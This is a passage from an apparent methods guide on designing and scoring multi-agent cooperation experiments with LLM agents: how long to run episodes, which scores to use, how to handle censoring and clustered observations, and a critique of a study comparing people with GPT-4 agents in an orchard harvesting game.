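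#### Forgetting and poor planning

Agents may also do worse in long episodes because they lose track of the task. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gradually lengthened tasks that involved websites, operating systems, databases and moving objects in a simulator. Across more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude models, agents that did well on short versions often failed on longer ones, and poor planning and forgotten constraints became the main causes of failure.

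None of these tasks was a social dilemma. But an agent in round 200 of a fishing game could similarly forget how fast the fish stock regrows, and its overfishing would then look like greed. Experimenters who ask agents about the rules should repeat the questions late in the game.

### When length makes little difference

Yadav and colleagues ran their simulated company for 10, 20 and 30 rounds to vary the length of the game. In it, ten copies of a model share information and lose nothing by doing so. The table shows tasks completed, as a percentage of what the scripted program completed in the same number of rounds, and the share of information requests that agents answered truthfully.

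| Model | Tasks, 10 rounds | Tasks, 20 rounds | Tasks, 30 rounds | Requests answered, 10 rounds | Requests answered, 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 77% | 79% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 76% | 41% | 68% | 100% | 79% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 66% | 65% | 61% | 88% | 72% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 66% | 37% | 39% | 100% | 54% |
| **o3-mini** | 55% | 50% | 49% | 87% | 63% |
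| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 36% | 30% | 25% | 63% | 37% |
| **o3** | 15% | 17% | 25% | 52% | 51% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 10% | 6% | 4% | 26% | 16% |

The models rank almost the same at 10 rounds as at 30. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini swap places, as do Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3, and the others keep their positions. A researcher who only wanted to separate the strongest models from the weakest could have stopped after 10 rounds.

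The results at 20 rounds fit less well, mainly because DeepSeek-R1 drops to fourth place before recovering. Its average at that length is very uncertain (84 ± 31 tasks, 95% confidence interval), and the paper's main results give a somewhat higher average. With five runs per length, chance could explain the drop.

GPT-5-mini answered every request in the ten-round version but only about half in the 30-round version, so anyone who tested it for only ten rounds would have concluded that it shares everything. The other seven models also answered a smaller proportion of requests in the 30-round version, though o3's rate barely changed.

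Part of this decline may be harmless. As information spreads, more agents hold each piece, so an agent can ask several of them and needs only one to answer. Even the scripted program answered only 96.5% of requests in the 30-round version, though its decline was much smaller than GPT-5-mini's.

Ten rounds were enough to rank the models because they allow about five complete cycles of the main activity. In each cycle, which takes about two rounds, an agent asks for information, receives it and submits a task. An agent that withholds information or forgets to submit tasks will usually do so in the first cycle. Information also doesn't run out, because senders keep a copy of what they share.

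In the lake, by contrast, each round leaves fewer fish for the next, and in Liu and colleagues' games, each defection stays in the visible record. A test has to run long enough for these changes in conditions to build up. If rounds mostly repeat, a few cycles are enough to rank very different models, though detecting a small difference between two models may still take more data.

### How to choose a length

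If the rules don't make it obvious how long a test should be, the best way to find out is to run some episodes much longer than the planned test and see when play settles.

1. **Estimate how soon a problem could appear.** Wang and colleagues measure the length of a task by the fewest actions that a perfect agent would need, rather than by how many an agent happens to take. A comparable figure for a shared resource is the number of rounds in which a mild overharvest would exhaust it. For an overharvest of 10%, this is 4 rounds in the pond and 26 in the lake.

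2. **Run a few pilot episodes several times as long as that.** The prompt, the visible record and the reasoning settings should be the same as in the main test. If nobody defects in the pilot, script a defection in some episodes to see what follows.

3. **Plot every episode round by round.** Averages can hide opposite outcomes. In one of Liu and colleagues' settings, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 66.6% of rounds on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 42.9 points. The runs must have ended up very far apart, so the average describes none of them well.

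4. **Plot the resource as well as the players' choices.** The group that takes 800 fish from the lake makes the same choice every round, so its catches look settled from the start. Only the falling stock shows that something is wrong. Total scores can hide the same problem. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, compared ways of prompting agents in GovSim, a simulation in which LLM agents share a resource. The total gain was 207 with one method and 400 with another, but a low total could come from an early collapse or from small catches throughout.

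5. **Find the point after which play no longer changes much.** Mao and colleagues compared each day's distribution of first defections with the next day's, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A small pilot may fail to detect a real change, so it is safer to add some rounds beyond the point where play seems to settle.

6. **Check whether a shorter test would give the same answer.** Cut the pilot episodes off at the proposed length and see whether the models come out in the same order as they do over the full run. If they don't, the test needs to be longer. Then run the main test with new episodes, so that a lucky pilot can't determine both the length and the result.

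Cutting episodes short only works if the players don't know when the game will end. Round ten of a game announced as ten rounds differs from round ten of a game announced as 100 because it is the last round. If the main test will have a known end, the pilot should include separate games with different announced lengths.

Sometimes players' behavior never stabilizes, or does so only after more rounds than people can be expected to play. Mao and colleagues solved this by spreading play over sessions of about 35 minutes a day, but the 94 people who finished earned an average of $107 each, or about $10,000 in total. If that is too expensive, people and agents can play the same short game, and the agents can then play a longer one alone. The agents can be compared with people only at the shorter length, and the longer game shows only whether the agents' behavior lasts.

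## Choosing the scores and the number of episodes

After choosing the episode length, an experimenter has to decide what to measure in each episode and how many episodes to run. A few episodes may be enough to estimate how often agents cooperate in round one, but estimating how often a shared resource collapses can take dozens.

### What each score leaves out

| Score | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
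|---|---|---|
| **Average cooperation rate** | Cooperative choices divided by all choices | When players defected, and which players did |
| **Cooperation by round** | Share of players who cooperate in each round | Differences between groups, if the plot averages over them |
| **Round of first defection** | First round in which anyone defects | Whether the players went back to cooperating |
| **Survival time** | Rounds until the resource runs out | How much the group harvested in the meantime |
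| **Total welfare** | Sum of all players' earnings | Who earned them |
| **Equality** | 1 minus the Gini coefficient (explained below) | How much there was to share |

Different patterns of play can produce the same average cooperation rate. If two players average 50% over ten rounds, both may have cooperated for five rounds and then defected for five, they may have alternated, or one may have cooperated throughout while the other defected throughout.

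In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) found that cooperation in groups of eight GPT-3.5 agents rose and fell in a two-round cycle that does not occur in the human data. Averaging over all rounds would have hidden this cycle.

Plotting cooperation by round reveals such cycles, but averaging the plots of several groups can create a false pattern. If five groups stop cooperating abruptly, one each in rounds 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the average falls steadily from 100% to 0%, although no group declined gradually.

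Total welfare can hide exploitation. Akata and colleagues paired Llama 2 and GPT-4 separately with a partner that always defected. Both pairs scored 100 points in total, but Llama 2 got none of its pair's points, while GPT-4 got almost half.

Equality has the opposite problem. The Gini coefficient compares every player's earnings with every other player's, so that

equality = 1 − (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n*² × average earnings),

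where *x*ᵢ is what player *i* earned and *n* is the number of players. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, three full contributors and one free-rider earn 24, 24, 24 and 44 tokens, for an equality of 0.87. If nobody contributes, everyone earns 20 and equality is a perfect 1. Equality therefore only makes sense next to total welfare.

The main score should fit the claim being tested. Total welfare suits a claim about group outcomes, while a claim about partnership needs both sides' earnings. None of the scores in the table directly measures recovery from a disruption. The harvesting study in the next section uses a score designed for that, called cooperative resilience. Experimenters should choose the main score before they see the results, because with several scores to choose from, they can often find one that favours any given model.

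### Episodes that end before anything breaks down

Another problem with survival time and the round of first defection is that they can be censored, in the statistical sense. If a group still has fish when the game stops at round ten, for example, we know the fish lasted more than ten rounds but not how many more.

Suppose ten groups fish for ten rounds each. Four groups collapse, in rounds 4, 6, 7 and 9, and six still have fish at the end. Leaving out the survivors gives an average survival time of 6.5 rounds, which ignores the most successful groups. Counting the survivors as ten gives 8.6, which is also too low, since they might have lasted much longer. Reporting that 60% of groups survived ten rounds and that the median survival time is more than ten rounds avoids both errors.

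When episodes have different lengths, as they do with a random end, even the share of groups that collapse can be misleading. For example, two of ten groups might collapse in round four, and the random draw might stop four others that still have fish after round five. If one of the remaining four then collapses in round eight and the other three reach round ten, three of the ten groups have collapsed, but four others were stopped too early to collapse in round eight.

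The Kaplan–Meier method handles this by calculating the chance of surviving each round from only the groups still playing, then multiplying these chances. Here, 8 of 10 groups survived round four and 3 of 4 survived round eight, so the estimated chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, which makes the estimated collapse rate 40% rather than 30%.

This works only if the reason an episode stopped had nothing to do with how close it was to collapse. Stopping an episode by a die roll meets this condition, but stopping it when the prompt gets too long may not. Groups in conflict might write longer messages, and their episodes would then be cut off just before collapsing.

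The round of first defection needs the same treatment, because recording a game with no defection as "round ten" would make it look the same as a game in which someone first defected in the last round.

### Why a matching average is weak evidence

A model can match people's average cooperation without playing as they do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing models with the hundreds of people who played a prisoner's dilemma on a network in an earlier experiment. In each round, a player chose once whether to cooperate or defect with all neighbours. The player earned 7 points from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing otherwise.

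In one version, 625 players sat on a regular grid with an average of four neighbours each. In another, 604 players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Each version also had a control condition in which the neighbours changed every round.

The researchers first ran nine open models on the grid, then chose Llama 4 for the remaining comparisons because its average cooperation was closest to people's. As in the human experiment, its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and it was about the same on both fixed networks. The table shows the average cooperation rate and its standard deviation across players.

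| Condition | People, average | People, spread | Llama 4, average | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid, fixed neighbours** | 36.8% | 17.0 points | 29.1% | 6.9 points |
| **Uneven network, fixed neighbours** | 40.5% | 15.8 points | 31.4% | 14.8 points |
| **Grid, changing neighbours** | 29.2% | 20.9 points | 23.8% | 4.7 points |
| **Uneven network, changing neighbours** | 32.2% | 20.9 points | 36.1% | 8.9 points |

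In three of the four conditions, people differed from one another more than twice as much as the agents did. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also simulated players who all cooperated at random at the average human rate. On the grid with changing neighbours, these players' cooperation rates were distributed slightly more like people's than Llama 4's were. The simulated players had an advantage because their average matched the human one by design.

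Llama 4 also responded to neighbours differently from people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how likely a player was to cooperate, given the share of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. On the fixed grid, Llama 4's probabilities typically differed from the human ones by about 40 percentage points for players who had just cooperated and about 24 points for players who had just defected. For players who had just defected, the trend as more neighbours cooperated was also the opposite of the human one.

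Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced the 40-point error to about 26 points, so people's inconsistency may explain some, but not all, of the mismatch.

The match in group averages is also less impressive because the researchers picked the best of nine models using the same human data. The games differed too, since agents saw only the previous round, whereas people could remember earlier ones. The researchers also told the agents in the prompt that their neighbours were human, which substantially affected how the agents played.

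This result seems to conflict with *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025), which reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, closely reproduces human cooperation. The study used 121 games that more than 500 people had played at a games festival in Barcelona. Mutual cooperation always gave each player 10 points, and mutual defection gave each 5. When only one player cooperated, that player got between 0 and 10 points and the defector got between 5 and 15, so only some of the games were prisoner's dilemmas. Each game lasted one round, and each model played each game 20 times.

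Across the 121 games, Llama's cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Predictions from the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, had a correlation of 0.78. Llama was therefore better at predicting which games people would cooperate in. Comparing only the overall averages would have favored the equilibrium, which predicted 50.0% cooperation, compared with 48.0% for people and 40.2% for Llama.

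The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried to reproduce the group's pattern across games, not the behaviour of individual players. The human players fell into recognisable types, such as the 17% who tended to cooperate in every game. Llama's 20 plays of each game aren't linked to its plays of the others, so they can't show whether it reproduces these types. Single-round games also can't show how an agent responds to a partner's earlier moves.

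Tuning probably accounts for some of the close match. When the researchers asked Llama for a one-word answer, its choices looked almost random. They then tested several versions of a step-by-step prompt and of a filter that rejected illogical answers, and kept those that produced the most cooperation in games where a lone cooperator earned at least as much as a lone defector. These are 21 of the 121 games, and high cooperation in them is one of the clearest features of the human data. A fairer test will be possible once people play the 320 new games for which the researchers have generated predictions.

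### What counts as one observation

Players in the same group react to one another, so their choices are not separate pieces of evidence. If one member of a fishing group starts overfishing in round two, the others may follow, and dozens of later decisions then reflect that one event. An independent group is a set of players whose results don't depend on those of any other set, so it counts as one observation.

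A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each group makes *m* decisions and any two decisions in a group have a correlation of ρ, then

effective observations = total decisions / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ).

If 10 independent groups make 40 decisions each, with a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the 400 decisions provide about as much information as 400/(1 + 39 × 0.5), or about 20, independent ones. At a cooperation rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is then about ±22 percentage points, compared with about ±5 if all 400 decisions were treated as independent.

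Doubling the number of decisions per group to 80 barely changes the effective sample size, since 800/(1 + 79 × 0.5) is still about 20. Doubling the number of groups to 20 instead raises it to about 39. The simplest sound analysis is to calculate one score per group and treat those scores as the data.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect in a maths test. A model's score on 100 problems varied between random draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals, which treat all problems as independent, contained the true score in only 51% of the ten-template draws.

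Experimental economists know this problem well. Healy's lecture slides, *Robust SEs, Clustering, Fixed & Random Effects*, describe ten sessions, each with 12 people who play 20 rounds and change partners at random. This produces 2,400 decisions, but one person's defection can affect later partners and spread through the session. The strictest count is therefore ten observations, one per session.

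*Session Effects in the Laboratory* notes that people in the same session may resemble one another more than they resemble people in other sessions, and proposes tests for this. But *Clustering Standard Errors at the "Session" Level* warns that calculating error bars by session can produce false positives, and that the experimental design should determine which unit to use. If groups stay fixed and never meet each other, the group is usually the right unit. If people change partners within a session, the session is safer, but the experiment then needs more than a handful of sessions.

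By this standard, the 625 players on Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' grid form one independent group, because a chain of neighbours connects them all. The researchers ran 20 more simulations and found that the agents' responses to neighbours barely changed, which a single run could not have shown. But in a mixed experiment where each person plays only with fresh copies of a model, every person is a separate group.

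Corrections for clustering can fail when there are few groups. With ten templates, 95% intervals computed by resampling whole templates contained the true score in only 85% of Qiu's draws. Intervals computed using a correlation estimated from other problems contained it at least 93% of the time. For games, that correlation could come from a pilot or an earlier experiment.

### Why more runs of one model are not more individuals

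A researcher who runs 100 episodes with one model learns how that model plays when given that prompt. The runs differ only because the model samples words at random, whereas 100 people would also differ in temperament, experience and what they think the game is about. More runs make the estimate for that model more precise but add no information about other models.

The same limit applies to prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the variation between test questions from the variation between a model's answers to the same question. Repeating a question reduces only the second kind. In the paper's worked example, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

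For a claim about how an agent plays in general, 20 prompt wordings with five runs each are usually more informative than one wording with 100 runs. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reacted strongly to the layout of the prompt, which a thousand runs with one layout would not have revealed.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, likewise distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on all questions like them. A fixed set is enough if a company will always use the same prompt. Otherwise the error bars have to include variation between prompts.

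Setting the temperature to 0 makes repeated runs give the same result but doesn't remove this variation. Suppose an agent's chance of cooperating is 40% with one wording and 60% with another. At temperature 0, it may always defect with the first and always cooperate with the second. Miller shows that if these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, setting the temperature to 0 triples the variance between questions. He advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results.

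### Why a few episodes can mislead

Results from only a few runs are especially misleading when groups end up either cooperating fully or not at all. Cera Palatsi and colleagues derive when this happens in a simple model where the higher-scoring choice spreads through a population. For example, suppose two cooperators score 10 each, two defectors score 5 each, and in a mixed pair the cooperator scores 2 and the defector 8. Cooperating then scores higher on average only if more than 60% of the population cooperates. A population that starts with 65% cooperating therefore ends with everyone cooperating, while one that starts with 55% ends with everyone defecting.

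LLM agents need not follow this model, but agents that cooperate only when others do can have a similar tipping point. Small random differences in the first rounds may then decide the outcome. If half of all groups collapse, three runs will all end the same way 25% of the time, which will make the result look consistent. Even with five runs per model, the observed collapse rates of two models that both have a true rate of 50% will differ by at least 40 percentage points about a third of the time.

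The average of such runs also doesn't match any actual group, as in *The Memory Curse*, where the runs split widely. Reporting how many groups collapsed is clearer.

According to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), many results from tests of AI agents are based on one run per agent and have no error bars. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about 9 runs per agent to detect an improvement of 2 percentage points and 36 to detect 1 point. But each of those runs covers a whole set of tasks, so much of the randomness averages out within it, while one episode of a game that either collapses or doesn't gives only one yes-or-no result. Distinguishing a 20% collapse rate from a 40% one takes about 80 episodes per model at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

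Pairing can reduce this number. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing systems on the same items and reporting a confidence interval for the difference. In a game, both models would get the same wordings, scripted partners and random endings. If the two models' results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

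### What a clean record rules out

The usual formula for error bars fails when every episode has the same result. If all ten groups avoid collapse, the survival rate is 100% and the formula gives a margin of error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula's error bars are often too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 72% to 100%.

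If each episode breaks down with probability *p*, the chance that five independent episodes all stay clean is (1 − *p*)⁵, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 45%. Five clean episodes therefore rule out, at the 95% level, only breakdown rates above about 45%. A Bayesian calculation of the type that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives a limit of 39%, which is hardly more reassuring.

| Clean episodes | Highest breakdown rate not ruled out |
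|---|---|
| **5** | 45% |
| **10** | 26% |
| **30** | 9.5% |
| **59** | 5% |

It takes 59 clean episodes to bring the limit just below 5%. This limit applies only to the conditions in the test. If all 59 episodes used the same prompt, another prompt could still produce frequent breakdowns. If each episode instead used a different, randomly chosen wording, the limit would apply to the average breakdown rate across all such wordings.

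The limit also applies only to episodes of the length tested. If the five clean episodes had ten rounds each, the agents got through 50 rounds without a breakdown. Assuming the risk is the same in every round, they would have a 5% chance of doing this at a risk of about 5.8% per round. At that risk, their chance of getting through 100 rounds would be about 0.25% (0.942¹⁰⁰). Five clean ten-round episodes are therefore compatible with near-certain breakdown by round 100.

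Even after 59 ten-round episodes without a breakdown, the chance of a breakdown in any ten rounds could still be as high as 5%. Because 100 rounds are ten times as long, the chance of at least one breakdown over that length could be as high as 40%.

### More episodes or longer ones

If the risk of a breakdown is the same in every round, only the total number of rounds matters. To show that fewer than 5% of 100-round games break down, an experimenter needs about 5,850 rounds without a breakdown, whether in 585 episodes of ten rounds or 59 episodes of 100. The short episodes often take less compute, because an agent that sees the full record has less to read in each round.

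But if the risk starts later, short episodes can't reveal it, however many there are. In the slowly growing lake, for example, a million ten-round episodes of mild overfishing would all look harmless. Ten-round episodes would also miss an agent that starts defecting only once its prompt contains 30 past rounds.

Suppose a budget covers 600 rounds and half of all groups break down between rounds 30 and 100. Sixty ten-round episodes would include no breakdowns, while six 100-round episodes would have a 98% chance of including at least one. If instead 5% of groups break down in the first ten rounds and none do so later, the chance of observing at least one breakdown is 95% with the sixty short episodes and 26% with the six long ones.

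Long pilot episodes can show when the risk of a breakdown begins, and the experimenter can then use the remaining rounds for episodes just long enough to include that period. For example, if the long episodes break down between rounds 20 and 30, another 600 rounds would allow 15 episodes of 40 rounds. If a revised agent completes all 15 without a breakdown, its true breakdown rate over 40 rounds could still be as high as 18%.

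## A worked case: people and GPT-4 agents harvesting a shared resource

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a simulated orchard. Each group had to keep its apple trees alive while a bot overharvested and shocks removed some apples. The people did better, whether or not they could communicate. This result is probably right for these groups in this game, but the design makes it hard to tell why the agents failed.

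### The orchard and its players

The game is Commons Harvest, part of Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's suite of multi-agent games. Players walk around a grid and eat apples for one point each. At each step, an empty spot may grow a new apple, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares. The orchard has six trees, with room for 64 apples in total. When a player takes a tree's last apple, that tree grows no more apples for the rest of the episode.

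Individual and group interests conflict most sharply over a tree's last apple. Suppose the tree would produce ten more apples over the rest of the episode if that one were left. A player who eats it gains one point, and the group loses the ten future apples. But if one player leaves it, another may eat it.

Players can defend a tree by firing a beam at anyone who overharvests. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test of LLM agents, used a version in which a hit takes a player out of the game for five steps. Players can also use the beam just to drive away competitors, so the number of attacks does not show how cooperative a group is.

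In the 2025 study, a bot that harvested unsustainably was present throughout. The nine scenarios varied the number of shocks (one, two or three) and the probability that the program removed each apple in a shock (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7). The table shows the average share of apples the shocks would remove if nobody ate any and none grew back.

| | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
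| **One shock** | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| **Two shocks** | 51% | 75% | 91% |
| **Three shocks** | 66% | 88% | 97% |

*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of shock but left at least one apple on each tree. If the 2025 study kept this rule, a shock could not kill a tree by itself, but it could leave several trees with a single apple each. Eating that last apple would then kill the tree permanently.

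The four conditions were people with and without communication, and agents with and without communication. Each episode lasted 250 steps. The agents ran on GPT-4 and followed a design called generative agents, which adds planning and reflection before the model chooses an action.

### How the resilience score works

The main outcome is cooperative resilience, a score for how well a group maintains its collective welfare through disruptions, relative to an undisturbed baseline. It combines four indicators: the number of apples, the number of living trees, how equally the players share the harvest, and how satiated they are. The calculation starts with one indicator and one disruption.

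Let *a* be the number of steps before the shock, *b* the number from the shock to the group's worst point, and *c* the number from there to the end of the recovery period. The recovery period runs until the next shock, according to the slides of a talk by the first author, Chacón Chamorro (2025), in *Resiliencia en sistemas multiagentes y la experiencia de un doctorado*. The score is

score = (*a* + *F* × *b* + *G* × *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

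*F*, the failure profile, compares the group with the baseline from the shock to the worst point. For apples, *F* is the number in the group's orchard summed over those steps, divided by the same sum for the baseline. *G*, the recovery profile, does the same for the recovery period. A group that matches the baseline throughout has *F* = *G* = 1 and scores 1.

Suppose the baseline orchard always has 40 apples and a shock hits the group's orchard at step 50. The group's orchard then averages 24 apples until its worst point at step 70, so *F* is 0.6. It averages 32 apples from there until step 100, so *G* is 0.8. The score is (50 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.8 × 30)/100, or 0.86.

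As printed, the formula in the 2025 study mistakenly counts the length of the period twice, because it defines the two profiles as integrals over time and then multiplies them by that length. In the example, a group that matched the baseline would have profiles of 20 and 30 and score (50 + 20 × 20 + 30 × 30)/100, or 13.5 instead of 1. Undisturbed play scores 1 only if the profiles are averages over time.

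Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues' 2024 paper avoids the problem by dividing one integral by another. The slides, from two weeks before the 2025 study appeared, contain the same formula. The error is therefore probably in the notation, not the calculation.

Anyone repeating the study still needs to know which version the program used. Suppose the baseline has 40 apples in the first half of a period and 10 in the second, while the group has 20 and then 10. Dividing the totals gives 30/50, or 0.6, while averaging the ratios for the two halves, 0.5 and 1, gives 0.75.

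Even with the correct formula, the score depends on when a shock happens. The formula seems to measure time from the start of the episode, so the steps before the shock count as perfect performance. If total collapse immediately follows a shock at step 200 of a 250-step episode, the apple score is still 200/250, or 0.8. The same collapse at step 50 scores 0.2. Scores are therefore easiest to compare between groups that had their shocks at the same steps.

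#### Combining shocks and indicators

When there are several shocks, groups that improve from one to the next score higher. The method averages two successive scores and multiplies the average by 1 plus the change between them. A group that scores 0.86 and then 0.76 gets 0.81 × 0.9, or 0.73, while one with the same scores in the reverse order gets 0.81 × 1.1, or 0.89. The result can't go below 0 or above 1.

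This rule fits the idea that a resilient group learns from disruptions, but it can favour a worse group. A group that scores 0.85 after each shock keeps its 0.85 and ranks below the group that improved from 0.76 to 0.86, even though the steady group did much better after the first shock and almost as well after the second.

Finally, the method combines the four indicators with a harmonic mean, which gives low values more weight than an ordinary average does. If three indicators score 0.9 and the fourth scores 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.75 and the harmonic mean is 0.6. A group that starves its members therefore can't make up for it by preserving many apples.

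### One baseline for all four conditions

The 2025 study measured people and agents against the same baseline, whereas the 2024 paper compared each type of agent with its own undisturbed play. The choice of baseline can reverse the result of a comparison.

Suppose people have an average of 40 apples without a shock and 30 after one, while agents have 10 without a shock and 9 after one. Measured against their own baselines, people score 0.75 after the shock and agents score 0.90, because the agents lost a smaller share of their apples. Measured against a shared baseline of 40 apples, people still score 0.75 but agents score only 0.23.

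Comparing each group with its own undisturbed baseline shows how much the group loses from a disruption, which is closer to the everyday meaning of resilience. But it overrates groups that manage the orchard badly even without a disruption. Once the undisturbed orchard is empty, the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. A shared baseline avoids these problems and measures every group against the same standard.

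The drawback is that the score no longer isolates resilience. Over any given period, it divides everyone's apples by the same number, so the group with more apples gets the higher profile. Agents that eat too fast from the first step will score low even if the shocks make no difference to them. The human advantage in the 2025 study therefore reflects both ordinary resource management and recovery from disruptions.

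The 2024 results show how odd scores can look when they are measured against an agent's own baseline. The table gives scores from Chacón Chamorro's slides, first for GPT-4 agents and then for agents trained specifically on this game through reinforcement learning, or trial and error.

| | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One shock** | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.92 |
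| **Two shocks** | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.24 / 0.90 | 0.24 / 0.80 |
| **Three shocks** | 0.38 / 0.97 | 0.46 / 0.89 | 0.29 / 0.78 |

GPT-4 agents scored 0.97 after the harshest single shock and 0.87 after the mildest. They may already have eaten so many apples that the harshest shock had little left to remove. If so, the disturbed and undisturbed orchards would have looked much alike. The difference could also be due to chance, because the example curves in the 2024 paper average only five episodes.

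Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues' 2024 paper also tested the agents by adding two overharvesting bots for a short, medium or long time instead of removing apples. The GPT-4 agents scored 0.91, 0.77 and 0.62, while the trained agents scored 0.86, 0.65 and 0.52. The 2025 study, which compared GPT-4 agents with people and used a shared baseline, suggests that they cope much less well with overharvesters than these scores imply.

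### What the short episodes showed

Communication made both people and agents more resilient, but even people who could not communicate were more resilient than agents who could. Better conversation therefore cannot be the main reason for the human advantage.

The state of the orchard fits these scores. People usually refrained from taking the last apples and finished with some left. Agents tended to take them all, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues report that the agents' orchards collapsed before step 250.

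The exact step matters because, as in the pond, a group that knows when the game ends has good reason to take everything just before then. A score that counts apples and trees penalises this last harvest, even though a collapse at step 245 might not be the clear failure that one at step 100 would be. Plotting the step at which each tree died would show whether the collapse came early or just before the end.

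Communication helped agents more than it helped people. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to people already coordinating well without it. The maximum score of 1 may also contribute, since a group at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1, while a group at 0.4 can gain up to 0.6. The agents' larger gain therefore does not show that they are better at using communication.

#### What they talked about

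People and agents both used their messages mostly to share observations about the orchard, people even more so than agents. People asked more questions, while agents used more of their messages to describe their own plans. Messages to form or confirm a joint plan were rare in both groups.

People therefore reached high resilience with few explicit agreements. They may have benefited simply from knowing where apples were scarce or what the bot was doing, but this is a guess without records of what each message led to.

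Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also converted each message into numbers that represent its meaning and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. Human messages formed a tight cluster, agents' messages spread over a wide area, and the two groups did not overlap. The researchers conclude that people and agents rely on fundamentally different semantic structures, which might make it harder for them to coordinate with each other.

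This is the weakest evidence in the study. People wrote in Spanish and the agents in English. The software was meant to place equivalent sentences in different languages close together, but may do so imperfectly, and the mapping method, t-SNE, can exaggerate the separation between clusters. The human messages were short and the agent messages long, so they might also separate because of style. Translating the messages into one language and matching them for length would be a simple check. Testing whether people and agents can coordinate would require mixed groups, which the study did not include.

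#### How many groups

The results do not include the number of independent groups used for each score. The error bars on the apple, tree, equality and satiation charts show the spread across the nine scenarios, not the number of groups. If the same people played all nine scenarios, their nine results would count as one observation for a claim about people in general.

The strength of the comparison depends on the number of groups. If there is no real difference between people and agents, the chance that three human groups all outscore three agent groups is 1 in 20. With five groups on each side, it is 1 in 252. A large, consistent gap can be convincing with only a few groups, but readers need to know that there was more than one.

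People elsewhere might also have done worse. *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* (2020) describes 16 Chinese and 15 Spanish groups that harvested a virtual forest for profit. Only one group from each country settled on the largest sustainable harvest. All the others took too much, and about half of them depleted the forest beyond recovery or were on course to do so.

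The forest and the orchard are different games, so these results don't contradict each other, but they make it risky to assume that people normally score well. People may have understood the danger more easily in the orchard, where the last apple on a tree was a visible warning. It would be useful to know how often human groups in the orchard failed, as well as their average score.

### Could the agents see what they were doing?

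People can see the whole map at once, but the agents depended on text. So an agent that eats the last apple may be greedy or may not have realised it was the last. The 2025 results can't distinguish between these explanations, but the earlier study by Mosquera and colleagues suggests poor understanding was a large part of the problem.

The researchers first showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the map as a grid of symbols. Both models had trouble working out where things were, so the researchers replaced the grid with sentences that gave each object's coordinates and the number of its tree. The program then passed only the ten nearest observations to the model. A full tree holds about 11 apples on average, so a single tree could fill the list.

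To recognise a tree's last apple from this text, an agent has to notice that the list includes only one apple from that tree and consider whether others might be outside the list or out of view. A person looking at a picture would just see one apple on a bare patch of grass.

Mosquera and colleagues told the agents how apples regrow, including that a tree with no apples left stays empty. They then told some agents to be cooperative and others to be selfish, and ran each version ten times. When the nearest apple was the last on its tree, all versions moved towards it about equally often. If the agents had understood the consequences of taking the last apple, the selfish ones should have moved towards it more often. The measure is imperfect because it included some cases where the agent could not see the apple.

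Agents told to cooperate also earned the least on average. They rarely attacked anyone, even when driving off an overharvester was the only way to protect a tree. Agents with no personality instruction earned the most, followed by those told to be selfish. A researcher who judged willingness to cooperate by points earned would have ranked the agents told to cooperate below those told to be selfish.

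Another result supports the same view. When two agents played with two overharvesting bots, the agents killed trees more often than the bots did. Mosquera and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agents sometimes restrained themselves to protect their long-term rewards. This is hard to reconcile with the number of dead trees, unless the agents tried to hold back and failed.

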